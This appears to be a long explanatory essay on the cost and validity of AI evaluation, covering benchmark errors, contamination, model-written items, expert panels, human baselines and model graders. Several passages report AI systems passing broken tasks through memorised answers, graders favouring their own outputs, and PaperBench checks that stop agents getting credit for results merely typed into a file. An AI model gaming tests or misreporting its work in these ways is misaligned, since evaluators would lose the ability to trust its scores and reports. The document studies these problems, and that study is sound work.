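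A model can pass some broken tasks. If 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken, a model that passes 80.3 per cent of the benchmark must pass at least a third of the broken ones. Weak tests explain some of those passes, and in others the model may have guessed a hidden requirement or remembered the solution.

The audits also show that collecting items automatically takes more expert work than it seems to. Each of 1,699 problems received three expert reviews, for a total of 5,097. The February audit added at least 828 reviews and the July audit another 1,430. The designers had avoided paying experts to write tasks, but experts then had to check them, and much of the checking came after the scores were already widely used.

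### Errors in items that experts wrote

Test items written by experts still need checking. Epoch AI had professional mathematicians write FrontierMath, a set of 350 original problems, most of which would take a specialist hours to solve. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 per cent of the set. The fault rate was almost as high in the hardest tier (19 of 50 problems) as in the rest (128 of 300).

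Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI knew of uncorrected errors in 2 per cent of the problems and assumed 10 per cent to be conservative.

Wrong answer keys are probably hard to notice on a very difficult test. When nearly every model fails a problem, a wrong key looks the same as a hard question, and few people have the time to solve the problem again. Once models can solve most of the set, it is a useful warning that a key may be wrong when several of them disagree with it. The audit of SWE-bench Verified used the same clue when it started from the problems that o3 kept failing.

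FrontierMath also has a closed answer format. The model must submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number, within 30 seconds. This makes grading almost free, but it limits the benchmark to problems whose answers a program can check. Much of a mathematician's work is writing proofs, and a correct final answer is only indirect evidence of that skill.

### Reuse, contamination and training towards the test

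When developers reuse a public benchmark, models may learn its answers during training. OpenAI first suspected this had happened with SWE-bench Verified when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task description did not specify. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

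OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about every task, for up to 15 turns each. GPT-5 knew the solutions, so a further model checked that it had not revealed too much. All three models could reproduce parts of some tasks or solutions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given little more than a task's ID number, wrote out the description and the exact fix. The models had therefore seen some of the material, but the test doesn't measure how much this memory added to their scores. The same method found fewer and milder cases in SWE-bench Pro.

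Faulty tests can favour a contaminated model over a more capable one. If a test requires a function name that the task description doesn't give, a model that remembers the original fix will pass, while a more capable model that has never seen the task will fail.

Developers can also train towards a test without any item leaking. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes a common suspicion that developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench tasks, with much the same effect as memorisation. A search for leaked items would not detect this. The model would have improved at short repairs to well-known Python projects, and its score would be misleading only as evidence of general programming ability.

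Keeping test items private helps prevent contamination, but outsiders then have to trust whoever holds them. OpenAI paid for the creation of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. Branford and Kraft report that OpenAI and the benchmark's developer kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI had announced its o3 results, and that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. Bean and colleagues recommend holding back some items and testing for contamination from the start. They also suggest procedurally generated tasks, which evaluators can replace if they leak.

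### Items that models write

A language model can write new test items faster than old ones leak. Anthropic gives this as a reason to automate item writing, since evaluations take a long time to develop and may soon lose their value through contamination or saturation.

Ethan Perez and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, made an early large-scale attempt in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022). They used language models to write 154 sets of questions about behaviour, such as whether a model repeats a user's political views back to them. Crowdworkers rated the questions as highly relevant and agreed with 90 to 100 per cent of the labels. Those checks are good evidence about the individual questions the workers saw, but they don't show whether the questions cover the whole construct, because they can't identify topics the model left out.

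Anthropic's later tool Bloom generates whole conversations. A researcher describes a behaviour, and Bloom generates scenarios that might provoke it. One model then plays the user in a conversation with the model under test, and another scores the transcript. As evidence of the tool's validity, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report in *Bloom* that its scores correlate strongly with labels they assigned by hand and reliably separate ordinary models from models they had deliberately made to misbehave.

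The correlation with hand labels suggests that Bloom scores transcripts much as a person would. The comparison with misbehaving models shows that Bloom can detect large differences, but differences between two commercial models are likely to be much smaller. Neither result shows that a behaviour found in 10 per cent of Bloom's scenarios would appear in close to 10 per cent of real conversations. The scenarios come from the writer model rather than real users, so the rate depends on what that model includes.

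*Story Imprinting* (2026), a study of whether assistants absorb traits from characters in their training stories, used Bloom to test whether an assistant gives harmful advice "in safety-critical scenarios" after a rude message. Bloom produced 12 scenarios. Some fit the description, such as those about insulin doses, drug interactions and a tripping circuit breaker, but reviving a sourdough starter and arguing with a landlord over a deposit do not seem safety-critical. The researchers may have welcomed the variety, and anyone can read 12 scenarios and remove a few. But nobody would read thousands, so the average score would cover a broader construct than the one described, without anyone noticing.

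Test items written by a model may also favour that model. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this mainly on machine translation. Models did better on texts they had written, even when the researchers had asked for varied texts, and the advantage grew when the same model also graded the translations. It was large enough that each model ranked itself first, against the consensus of the others. More varied source texts reduced this advantage but did not remove it.

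The effect does not appear everywhere. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) tests how models respond when a person's social roles conflict, using scenarios that GPT-4.1 wrote. Its designers had Gemini 2.5 Flash write a second version, and Gemini 2.5 Flash came first on both, so they concluded that the benchmark is free of this bias. The result rules out an advantage large enough to put GPT-4.1 first, but a smaller one could still have narrowed the gap between the two models on GPT-4.1's own scenarios. A designer should compare the size of the gap on the two versions as well as which model came first.

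Model-written items can differ in difficulty too. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of bibliographic tasks built on machine-written texts, cites an experiment by Gill and colleagues, who had models write new versions of two reading-comprehension datasets. The new items met the original guidelines for annotators, but models found them easier than the human-written ones. *SHELF* also cites Majurski and Matuszek, who found that questions models wrote from real documents could reproduce the rankings from benchmarks compiled by people. Real documents presumably help because they contain details that a model would not have invented.

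Automatic filters remove some of the bad items. In *BenchBench* (Zheng and Liu, 2026), several models designed tests in fields such as medicine and mathematics. They produced 16,700 items, of which about 15,000 passed the checks. Programs verified the answers where they could, and a model judged the rest with a rubric. If the judging model makes the same error as the model that wrote the item, the faulty item can pass.

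### When a flawed test can still rank models

Defenders of large benchmarks can reply that an imperfect test can still show which of two models is better. If the faults lower every model's score equally, the ranking is correct even though the scores are wrong. Whether they do depends on how the models perform on the faulty items.

Let b be the share of faulty items, p a model's pass rate on the sound items, and m its pass rate on the faulty ones. Its score is then

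score = (1 − b)p + bm.

If model A is better than model B on the sound items, it stays ahead as long as

(1 − b)(p_A − p_B) > b(m_B − m_A).

When no model can pass the faulty items, the right-hand side is zero and those items don't change the models' order, but they make every score too low and shrink the gaps between models. FrontierMath seems to have been close to this case. backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a digest of Epoch's announcements, reports that the corrections raised scores and left the rankings broadly similar.

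The ranking of models is less reliable when some have an advantage on the faulty items, for instance because they remember the answers or wrote the questions. Suppose model A leads model B by 5 points on the sound items. If 30 per cent of the items are faulty, as in SWE-bench Pro, B overtakes A if it scores over about 12 points higher on those items. The February audit found faults in 16 per cent of all 500 SWE-bench Verified problems, and at that rate B needs an advantage of about 26 points. But if A leads by only 1 point, an advantage of about 2.3 points is enough at the 30 per cent fault rate. Adding more items from the same source does not change these thresholds, because the share of faulty items stays the same.

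Rankings are therefore least trustworthy between closely matched models, which are the ones buyers usually want to compare. In July 2026, Snorkel AI (2026) reported a three-way tie on its own coding benchmark between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each had solved 33 tasks to the required standard, but only 13 of those tasks were the same for all three. If a few tasks turned out to be faulty, any of the three models might come first.

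Even a test with no errors in its answer key can rank models in the wrong order if it omits something the user cares about. In METR's sample, GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 problems and Claude Opus 4 on 60, so they get almost the same score on the benchmark. But METR found GPT-5 substantially weaker than the Anthropic models on code quality. A company that cares only whether the code runs could choose either model, but one whose programmers have to maintain the code for years would have good reason to prefer Claude Opus 4.

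## What expert work costs and what it adds

METR could detect a difference in code quality between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 only because people who maintain the software had read the code. Experts can also define an evaluation's construct, write items, set a human baseline, grade answers, or probe a model without a script.

### Defining the construct

The health company could begin by paying doctors and nurses to decide what "safe" means. *Ontology-Based Contextual AI Evaluations (OB-CAIE) Methodology* (Hollek, Zargham and Kumar, 2026) proposes a procedure for this. Experts first map the concepts in their field and how they relate. The experts and evaluators then break each broad requirement into criteria that a grader can mark "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

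One example is a chatbot that advises the public during a measles outbreak. Its replies must not increase transmission, and one criterion for this requirement is that it asks about the user's vaccination status if the user hasn't given it. Experts weight each criterion by the harm a failure could do, so failing to ask about vaccination counts for far more than failing to ask for a name. The evaluator can then report what share of the weighted criteria the test covered.

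This work mainly improves content validity, because an engineer might never think of the vaccination question. If five clinicians spent two days on it at $150 an hour, the company would pay $12,000, less than half the $30,000 it budgeted for writing 200 questions. The procedure dates from September 2026, so it is still supported mostly by argument rather than evidence.

### GDPval: professionals as writers and graders

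In OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals write and grade realistic work. *GDPval* covers the nine sectors that each contribute over 5 per cent of US GDP and, within each, the mainly digital occupations with the highest total earnings. An occupation counted as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60 per cent of its work, weighted by importance and frequency, as digital. This gave 44 occupations, which together earn $3 trillion a year.

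The writers needed at least four years' experience and had 14 on average. They also had to pass an interview, a background check and a quiz, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each task consists of a request based on the writer's own work, often with reference files, and the finished product, such as a spreadsheet or slide deck. Reviewers checked each task at least three times and five times on average. One reviewer had to come from the writer's occupation and confirm that the task was representative and that a colleague could do it with the information given.

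The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each occupation. A task takes a professional 8.6 hours on average, worth $391 at the median wage for the job. The solutions come to about 11,400 hours of work, or $517,000, not counting some 6,600 reviews. OpenAI may have paid less where writers adapted work they had already done, or more because people this experienced usually earn above the median.

Professionals from the same occupations rated GDPval's tasks 4.4 out of 5 for representativeness, which is good evidence of content validity for the kind of work included. But the tasks exclude work that depends on talking to colleagues, using proprietary software or handling personal data. The requests are also unusually complete. In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut them to 42 per cent of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, and GPT-5 did worse. A good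 GDPval score is therefore weaker evidence about a whole job than about its well-specified parts.

For grading, OpenAI used a public subset of 220 tasks, five per occupation. A professional from the occupation read the request and ranked at least two unlabelled pieces of work, one by a person and the rest by models. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, matching or beating the human work in 47.6 per cent of comparisons.

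The graders also gave reasons for their choices, which an answer key cannot provide. Claude did especially well on appearance, such as layout, and GPT-5 on accuracy. A buyer who cares only about correct figures might therefore prefer GPT-5, despite its lower overall score. Other professionals then reviewed a sample of the tasks GPT-5 had lost. Its work was judged bad or catastrophic in about 29 per cent of their ratings (catastrophic in roughly 3 per cent) and better than the winning version in 23 per cent.

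That last figure is in line with how much graders disagreed overall. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the human and 0.5 for a tie, and defined the agreement between two graders as 1 minus the difference between their verdicts. Agreement was 70.8 per cent between professionals, and 65.7 per cent between professionals and an automated grader built on GPT-5.

Two graders choosing at random would agree half the time. The professionals were 21 points above that level and the automated grader 16, so the five-point gap is about a quarter of the professionals' margin over chance. Agreement also depends on how good the models are. GPT-4o won only 12.5 per cent of its comparisons, and two graders who each picked the human's work at random in 87.5 per cent of cases would agree 78 per cent of the time. Agreement was highest for the weakest models. The automated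 grader did worse on output from OpenAI's own stronger models, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider it a full substitute for experts.

Expert grading is expensive because it has to be repeated for each model. Each model completed each task three times, and three people graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. A comparison took over an hour on average, and 109 minutes when the grader was new to the task. That suggests between 2,000 and 3,600 hours per model, or roughly $94,000 to $170,000 at median wages. The figure could be lower if graders ranked several models in one sitting. Even so, after a few models OpenAI would probably have spent more on grading than the solutions were worth.

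### Human baselines

A human baseline makes a score easier to interpret. METR's headline measure, the time horizon, depends entirely on one. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes how METR collected these times. For the longer tasks, METR hired contractors with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The contractors worked in the same computer environment as the AI agents, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. It paid them for up to eight hours per task, with bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than others. METR's own staff did the shortest tasks, which take seconds. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times.

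METR used more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in total. Those hours would cost about $379,000 at the $150 an hour that the health company pays its doctors. Only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so many of the hours produced no usable completion time.

The pay scheme affected the measurements. Contractors could earn more by guessing or giving up quickly on a hard task and moving on to an easier one. Kwa and colleagues applied their formula for models to the contractors and got a time horizon of about 1.5 hours, which they consider artificially low. The contractors were paid to work for up to eight hours. Using only successful attempts also makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because it leaves out people who were slow or unlucky.

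Contractors' unfamiliarity with the code, by contrast, lengthens the measured times. On a few real problems from METR's software, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it. In one case a maintainer needed 5 minutes and a contractor 81. A two-hour horizon could therefore mean two hours of work for a newcomer but perhaps 20 minutes for a colleague who knows the project. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the latest results, also warns that its times probably overestimate how long an expert would need.

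Human baselines become more expensive as models improve, because the informative tasks get longer. In January 2026 METR (2026) increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human completion times for only 5 of the 31, compared with 6 of the original 14, and used estimates for the rest. Getting three successful completions of each of the other 26 tasks would cost about $187,000 at $150 an hour, if every attempt took eight hours and half failed. METR had already bought 2,529 hours of work, so it could perhaps afford this. The lack of measured times may therefore have as much to do with the difficulty of finding suitable people quickly as with cost.

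METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. It calculated the interval by resampling tasks and runs, which does not capture an error common to all the estimated human times. The forum post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* shows how sensitive a horizon can be to human performance in an extreme case. It defines the horizon as the point where the model's success rate crosses that of METR's contractors, which produces the absurd figure in the title. Assuming that better-motivated people would do about twice as well on the longest tasks reduces the figure to 35.9 minutes. METR's own measure is much less sensitive than this, but comparisons between models and people on long tasks clearly need better human data.

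### How many people should grade each answer

OpenAI paid for three grades on each piece of work. For the same money, it could have had three times as many pieces graded once each. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) describes a Google Research and Rochester Institute of Technology study of this trade-off.

The researchers built a simulator from four collections of human ratings, one of which has separate labels for three questions:

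| Dataset | Items | Raters |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 107,620 social media comments | 17,280 |
| DICES (chatbot safety) | 350 conversations | 123 |
| D3code (offensiveness) | 4,554 items | 4,309, from 21 countries |
| Jobs (three questions) | 2,000 tweets | 5 per tweet |

The simulator generates human ratings and the answers of two models, one of which is better. It checks whether an evaluation with a given number of items and raters per item would find a statistically significant difference. The researchers tried thousands of combinations, with 1 to 500 raters per item. They concluded that the usual one to five raters are often too few and that evaluators often need more than ten. About 1,000 ratings in total could be enough if they are divided well between items and raters per item.

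The best split between items and raters per item depends on the metric. Adding items usually helps most when measuring how often a model matches the majority view, but measuring whether it captures the spread of opinion requires more raters per item.

Suppose 70 per cent of people would call a comment toxic. Model A predicts 70 per cent, which is right, and model B predicts 100 per cent. The evaluator scores each model by the distance between its prediction and the share of sampled raters who called it toxic.

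| Raters per item | Average error of A | Average error of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.30 |

With one rater, the observed share can only be 0 or 100 per cent, so the perfect model looks worse than the overconfident one. Adding thousands of such single-rater items would only make the evaluator more certain of that wrong conclusion.

Suppose accuracy is measured against the majority label, and raters split 70 to 30 on every item. A single rater gives the majority label 70 per cent of the time, so a model that is truly 10 points more accurate than another will appear about 4 points better. The better model still scores higher, and more items make the difference easier to detect. Three raters per item would raise the apparent gap to 5.7 points, but the same budget would cover only a third as many items. Random error would then grow by a factor of 1.7,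 which is more than the gap would grow.

Other research fits this pattern. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compared one rating on each of n documents with two ratings on each of n/2, and found that single ratings gave consistently more stable rankings. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which also used simulation, found cases where up to 100 ratings per item made the results more reproducible for the same total number of ratings. The best number per item may be higher still once raters' habits are considered. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for the same person rating many items, that number rose from 40 to 100 for one metric on the DICES data, and the total budget had to rise too.

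These calculations treat ratings as the only expense. If items cost money as well, and the evaluator wants a precise average score, the best number of graders per item is

K = √[(cost of an item / cost of a grade) × (variance between graders / variance between items)].

The health company pays $150 for each question and $15 for each doctor's grade, a cost ratio of 10. If the two variances are equal, K, the number of graders per answer, is √10, or about three. If ten models share the cost of the question, the cost ratio falls to 1 and one grader per answer is enough.

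The figure of ten or more raters also comes from subjects on which people legitimately differ, such as what is offensive, where disagreement among people from 21 countries is part of what the evaluator wants to measure. But if two doctors disagree about a maximum dose, at least one is wrong, and the company should probably pay them to resolve the disagreement before it pays eight more doctors for their judgements.

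### Probing a model without a script

An expert who probes a model freely can follow up a suspicious answer and find failures that nobody had written a test item for. This improves the evaluation's coverage but, like any red teaming, can't show how common a failure is. It also takes skilled people's time and access to the model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reports that some outside testers now get days instead of weeks before a release, and often share a connection that limits how many queries they can send.

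Some evaluations require secret information that is scarce and expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. He said his team would need to buy information about such flaws on the exploit market, where one can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and the Russian and North Korean governments bid up prices.

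By one businessman's estimate, 20 items for an unusual benchmark would cost $1 million to $2 million at those prices, and an item would lose much of its value once the flaw became public. An AI company told him that its model could use the open internet to find new flaws instead. That would save the money but could put real systems at risk during the test.

### Panels that disagree, err and disperse

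In *EuroExec*, Arnal, Denfir and colleagues (2026) at the company Sovrano AI describe in detail how an expert panel behaves. They recruited 47 people with experience in European business, who wrote 413 questions about executive decisions, such as a German personnel matter that has to go through a works council. Each question came with a checklist of 5 to 10 things a good answer should do. Two experts per question then graded the answers of six models, using the checklist, a general rubric and a ranking. Each expert needed about five hours per question, so the whole exercise took more than 4,000 hours.

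The experts often disagreed. The correlation between two experts' rankings of the same answers (Kendall's τ) was 0.34, so they put a pair of answers in the same order about 67 per cent of the time, close to GDPval's 71 per cent. Agreement was somewhat higher on the checklists, at 0.43, probably because a checklist leaves less room for personal judgement. Detailed rubrics, like those that experts helped write for OpenAI's HealthBench and PaperBench, are based on the same idea.

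Noisy individual grades can still produce a clear ranking. Arnal and colleagues estimated that 100 questions would typically have been enough to separate each model from the next at the 1 per cent significance level. On that estimate, about 1,000 hours of grading would have ranked the six models, a quarter of the hours the company spent. A model grader, DeepSeek v4-Pro, ranked them in the same order as the experts but exaggerated the differences. The gap between the best and worst models on the five-point rubric was 1.1 points in the experts' grades and 1.8 in DeepSeek's.

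The comparison with human experts is less reliable. A question counted as solved if the answer averaged at least 3 out of 5 on the rubric and met at least 60 per cent of the checklist. Experts answered 33 of the questions and solved 92.4 per cent of them, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, solved 56.9 per cent of the full set. But these experts had also written the questions and checklists, so they knew what the graders would look for. The designers also kept only questions on which a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, met no more than 60 per cent of the checklist. Both choices favour the humans, and a fairer baseline would use experts who had never seen the checklists.

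Expert panels are also small and rarely typical of a profession. EuroExec had 10 to 14 experts in each of its four fields, and some occupations in GDPval may have had as few as five. GDPval's recruiters looked for promotions and professional recognition, and most of METR's contractors had attended highly ranked universities. These experts may write better tasks than the average worker, but their work sets a higher standard for models to match. Their idea of a typical problem may also reflect a few large employers.

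Experts make mistakes too, as the errors in FrontierMath showed. Florian Brand, a research engineer at Prime Intellect, told ChinaTalk's *AI Evals for the Situation Room, Explained* that evaluation designers have moved from relying on undergraduates to PhD students to leading specialists. Even the specialists are sometimes wrong when the model is right.

Expert panels are hard to reuse when new models arrive. Arnal and colleagues say that adding newer models becomes steadily less feasible as they lose access to the original experts. If a new panel graded only the new model, a difference in strictness could look like a difference in ability. Most of EuroExec's graders gave average rubric scores between 3.5 and 4.0, while only 0.23 points separated the best two models. The evaluator can ask the new panel to regrade some old answers, but this adds to the cost. GDPval partly avoids the problem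 because every model's work is compared with the same human work, and a strict grader is strict with both. However, evaluators still have to find qualified people in 44 occupations each time.

### Whether elite judgement is the bottleneck

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that top experts' judgement is now the scarce resource in AI measurement. In their model, an item's power to separate the leading models is

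d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z),

where θ is the item's difficulty, c is the ability of the best models, and z is how far the item has leaked or developers have trained towards it. The function φ is highest when difficulty matches ability. Saturation therefore forces designers to write harder items as models improve. Esposito and Zhang say that few people can write these, and that the cost of an item therefore rises faster and faster with its difficulty.

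The accelerating cost is an assumption of the model. Esposito and Zhang support it with pay data on over 1,000 professionals from micro1. The company supplies experts for AI training and evaluation, so it benefits if clients believe that experts are scarce. These professionals earned on average 15 to 25 per cent more per hour than in their main jobs, and those in the top quarter for task difficulty and credential scarcity earned 35 to 50 per cent more. After adjustment for field, credentials and experience, the premium was 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest.

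This is evidence that difficult work pays better, but a premium of 50 per cent would raise a $150 hourly rate only to $225. Hourly rates don't show how long each item takes, so costs could still rise sharply if harder items take many more hours. The data also cover training and evaluation work in general, so they can't show whether the best-paid people write items that better distinguish between models.

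EuroExec is a partial counterexample to the claim of scarcity. Its experts received stipends based on early-career salaries, and their questions still separated six recent models. But they needed about 30 rewriting attempts on average to make their questions hard enough for Claude Haiku 4.5, so the difficulty did take extra resources, mostly time. METR's missing baselines are also mainly due to the hours required, since the tasks call for competent engineers more than for the best in the world. The claim fits research mathematics and unpublished software flaws much better.

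Esposito and Zhang also define a benchmark's validity as how well it separates the leading models, which is narrower than the usual meaning. If every leading model sends patients with crushing chest pain to hospital, a test item about that symptom doesn't help rank them. The health company would still want the item in the test, and an ordinary doctor could write it in an hour.

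## Replacing the expert grader with a model

Using a model grader instead of doctors would save the health company almost $147,000 over ten chatbots. The company can make this switch only if the model's grades support the same claim as the doctors' grades would.

### How a model grader works

You, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge*, describe an ordinary model grader as a function:

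verdict = J(x, C),

where x is the answer to be graded and C is everything else the evaluator puts in the prompt. For the health company, C would contain the patient's message, the grading instructions, a rubric and the required format for the grade. The grader returns a grade, usually with a short explanation, and a program extracts the grade and adds it to the chatbot's total.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of the method. In pairwise comparison, the grader compares two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. The evaluator can add a reference answer in either case. Pairwise comparison detects small differences better, but ten chatbots form 45 pairs, so the company would need 45,000 comparisons instead of 10,000 single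 grades. Single grades are more likely to shift if the evaluator later switches graders.

The last step is to check how often the model agrees with experts who grade a sample of the same answers. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80 per cent of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

### Position, length, own style and limited knowledge

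The same study identified four weaknesses, the first of which was position bias. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then showed the graders each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65 per cent of cases and Claude-v1 in only 24 per cent. When the verdicts differed, both models mostly favoured whichever answer came first. An evaluator can deal with this by running each comparison in both orders and counting a win only if the same answer wins twice, but this doubles the cost.

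One test of whether model graders prefer longer answers used 23 answers containing lists. A reworded copy of each list was pasted in front of the original, which made the answer longer without adding information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

The evidence that graders favour their own style was weaker. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate 10 per cent higher than human voters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate 25 per cent higher. But the graders also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so Zheng and colleagues drew no firm conclusion. Xu and colleagues' translation experiments, in which each model ranked itself first, are better evidence of this bias.

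Graders also made mistakes, both on problems they could not solve and on some they could. On ten mathematics questions shown in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, even though it could solve some of the problems when asked separately. The number fell to six when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, and to three when it was given a reference answer.

These error rates come from models that developers replaced long ago, but the problems have not gone away. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, still lists order, length and self-preference among the weaknesses of model graders, citing work from 2024. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a related problem in grading software. His graders gave too much credit for tidy structure and helpful comments, and too little weight to faults that would appear only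 when the code ran. Rewriting the rubric soon stopped helping. This is one engineer's experience with 54 code directories, only 15 of which people had scored, but it resembles METR's finding that code that passes tests is not always good code.

You et al. explain why a better prompt can't fix every error. A grader that only reads what the evaluator supplies cannot check whether a program runs, or whether a dose matches prescribing advice issued after the grader was trained. They survey graders that can run code, search for documents and inspect files before giving a verdict. The gains on existing tests of graders have been uneven, and the extra steps cost money. But those tests mostly measure agreement with human preferences, so they may understate the benefit of being able to look things up.

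*When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study of how graders rate the relevance of search results, suggests that a grader's stated confidence is a poor guide to which cases are doubtful enough to send to an expert. In one set of comparisons, the model Gemma's average confidence was 0.979 when it was right and 0.964 when it was wrong.

### HealthBench: physicians write the criteria

Experts can still decide what counts as a good answer while a model does the repetitive grading. OpenAI designed HealthBench (2025) this way. It contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, and physicians wrote separate criteria for each one. The criteria cover accuracy, completeness, awareness of context, communication and following instructions, and each is worth between −10 and 10 points. *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. An answer earns 7 points if it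 states that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 if it recommends a double dose of warfarin after a missed one.

A model decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score for one conversation is

score = points for all criteria met / total positive points available.

Suppose a conversation has criteria worth 7, 3 and −8 points. An answer that meets the first and the last scores (7 − 8) / 10, or −0.1. The model's overall score is the average over all conversations, limited to the range from 0 to 1.

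Physicians also graded a sample of answers, so OpenAI could check the grader, GPT-4.1, against them. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 of these examples. They used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to criteria met and not met. A perfect grader scores 1 and random grading scores about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, who scored 0.681 against each other.

GPT-4.1 therefore matched physicians at least as well as another physician would, but neither figure is high. The comparison also does not show that a single model grader repeats the same mistake wherever it applies, while the mistakes of fifty physicians with different habits will partly cancel out.

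The design saves money because the physicians' work can be reused. Agnoli and colleagues used it to assess Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries above search results, on about 3,500 questions with 41,180 criteria in total. If a doctor took one minute per criterion, grading would take 686 hours and cost about $103,000 at $150 an hour. The overviews earned 38.2 per cent of the available points. Where physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2 per cent of the overviews made it. Harmful claims that nobody anticipated are harder to catch with this kind of grading.

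Criteria that are right in one country can also be wrong in another. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan, which meant changing details such as emergency numbers, blood-pressure guidelines and the ingredients of a cough syrup. GPT-5.5 drafted the changes with citations, a specialist accepted or revised them, and two other physicians reviewed the result. The specialists rewrote only 4.4 per cent of the criteria from scratch, so a model can apparently save experts much of the writing as well, provided they still read every line.

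Hisada and colleagues then compared the adapted criteria with a plain machine translation on 18 models. About 91 per cent of model pairs came out in the same order under both versions (Kendall's τ of 0.817), and the average score moved by only 0.027. But on the criteria whose text had changed, 17.7 per cent of the verdicts flipped, compared with 7.3 per cent from the noise of regrading, and many of the wrong verdicts cancelled out in the scores. The plain translation could therefore be enough for a buyer who only wants a rough ranking, but not for a developer who wants to know which advice is unsafe in Japan.

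### PaperBench: $66 or $830 a paper

*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, applies the same division of labour to far longer work. AI agents must reproduce the results of 20 recent machine-learning papers without using the original code. When an agent finishes, the evaluators run its code on a fresh machine, so that it cannot get credit for results it merely typed into a file.

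One author of each paper helped write its rubric. OpenAI contacted 42 authors to find 20 who would help, and each rubric took several weeks. Each rubric is a tree that starts with the replication of the whole paper and divides into smaller requirements until an expert could check one in under 15 minutes. The 20 rubrics contain 8,316 of these smallest requirements, which the grader marks as met or not met. A weighted average at each branch then combines the marks into a score for the paper.

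Checking one submission by hand took tens of hours. The model grader assesses one criterion at a time, using the paper, the criterion and the most relevant files. Starace and colleagues tested several graders against human grades for partial replications of five papers.

| Grader | F1 (agreement with human grades) | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.49 | $0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.59 | $8 |
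| GPT-4o | 0.73 | $120 |
| o1-mini | 0.78 | $72 |
| o3-mini | 0.83 | $66 |
| o1 | 0.84 | $830 |

PaperBench estimated that a human expert would cost $1,200 to grade one attempt (12 hours at $100 an hour). It used o3-mini instead, which was almost as accurate as o1 for about a twelfth of the price. The 0.01 difference between their scores could easily be chance, because the test included only five papers. In the main experiment, each agent attempted all 20 papers three times, so grading one agent cost about $4,000 with o3-mini and would have cost about $50,000 with o1. GPT-4o was less accurate than o3-mini and cost almost twice as much, so a grader's accuracy needs to be tested rather than inferred from its price.

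Running the agents cost more than grading them, at about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for all 20. Starace and colleagues therefore offer a cheaper variant, PaperBench Code-Dev, in which the grader reads the code but nobody runs it to check the results. This lowers the cost of grading to about $10 per paper. They also expected the agents' runs to take half as long, because the agents no longer have to run the experiments. On those estimates, one pass through the 20 papers would cost $4,200 instead of $9,320.

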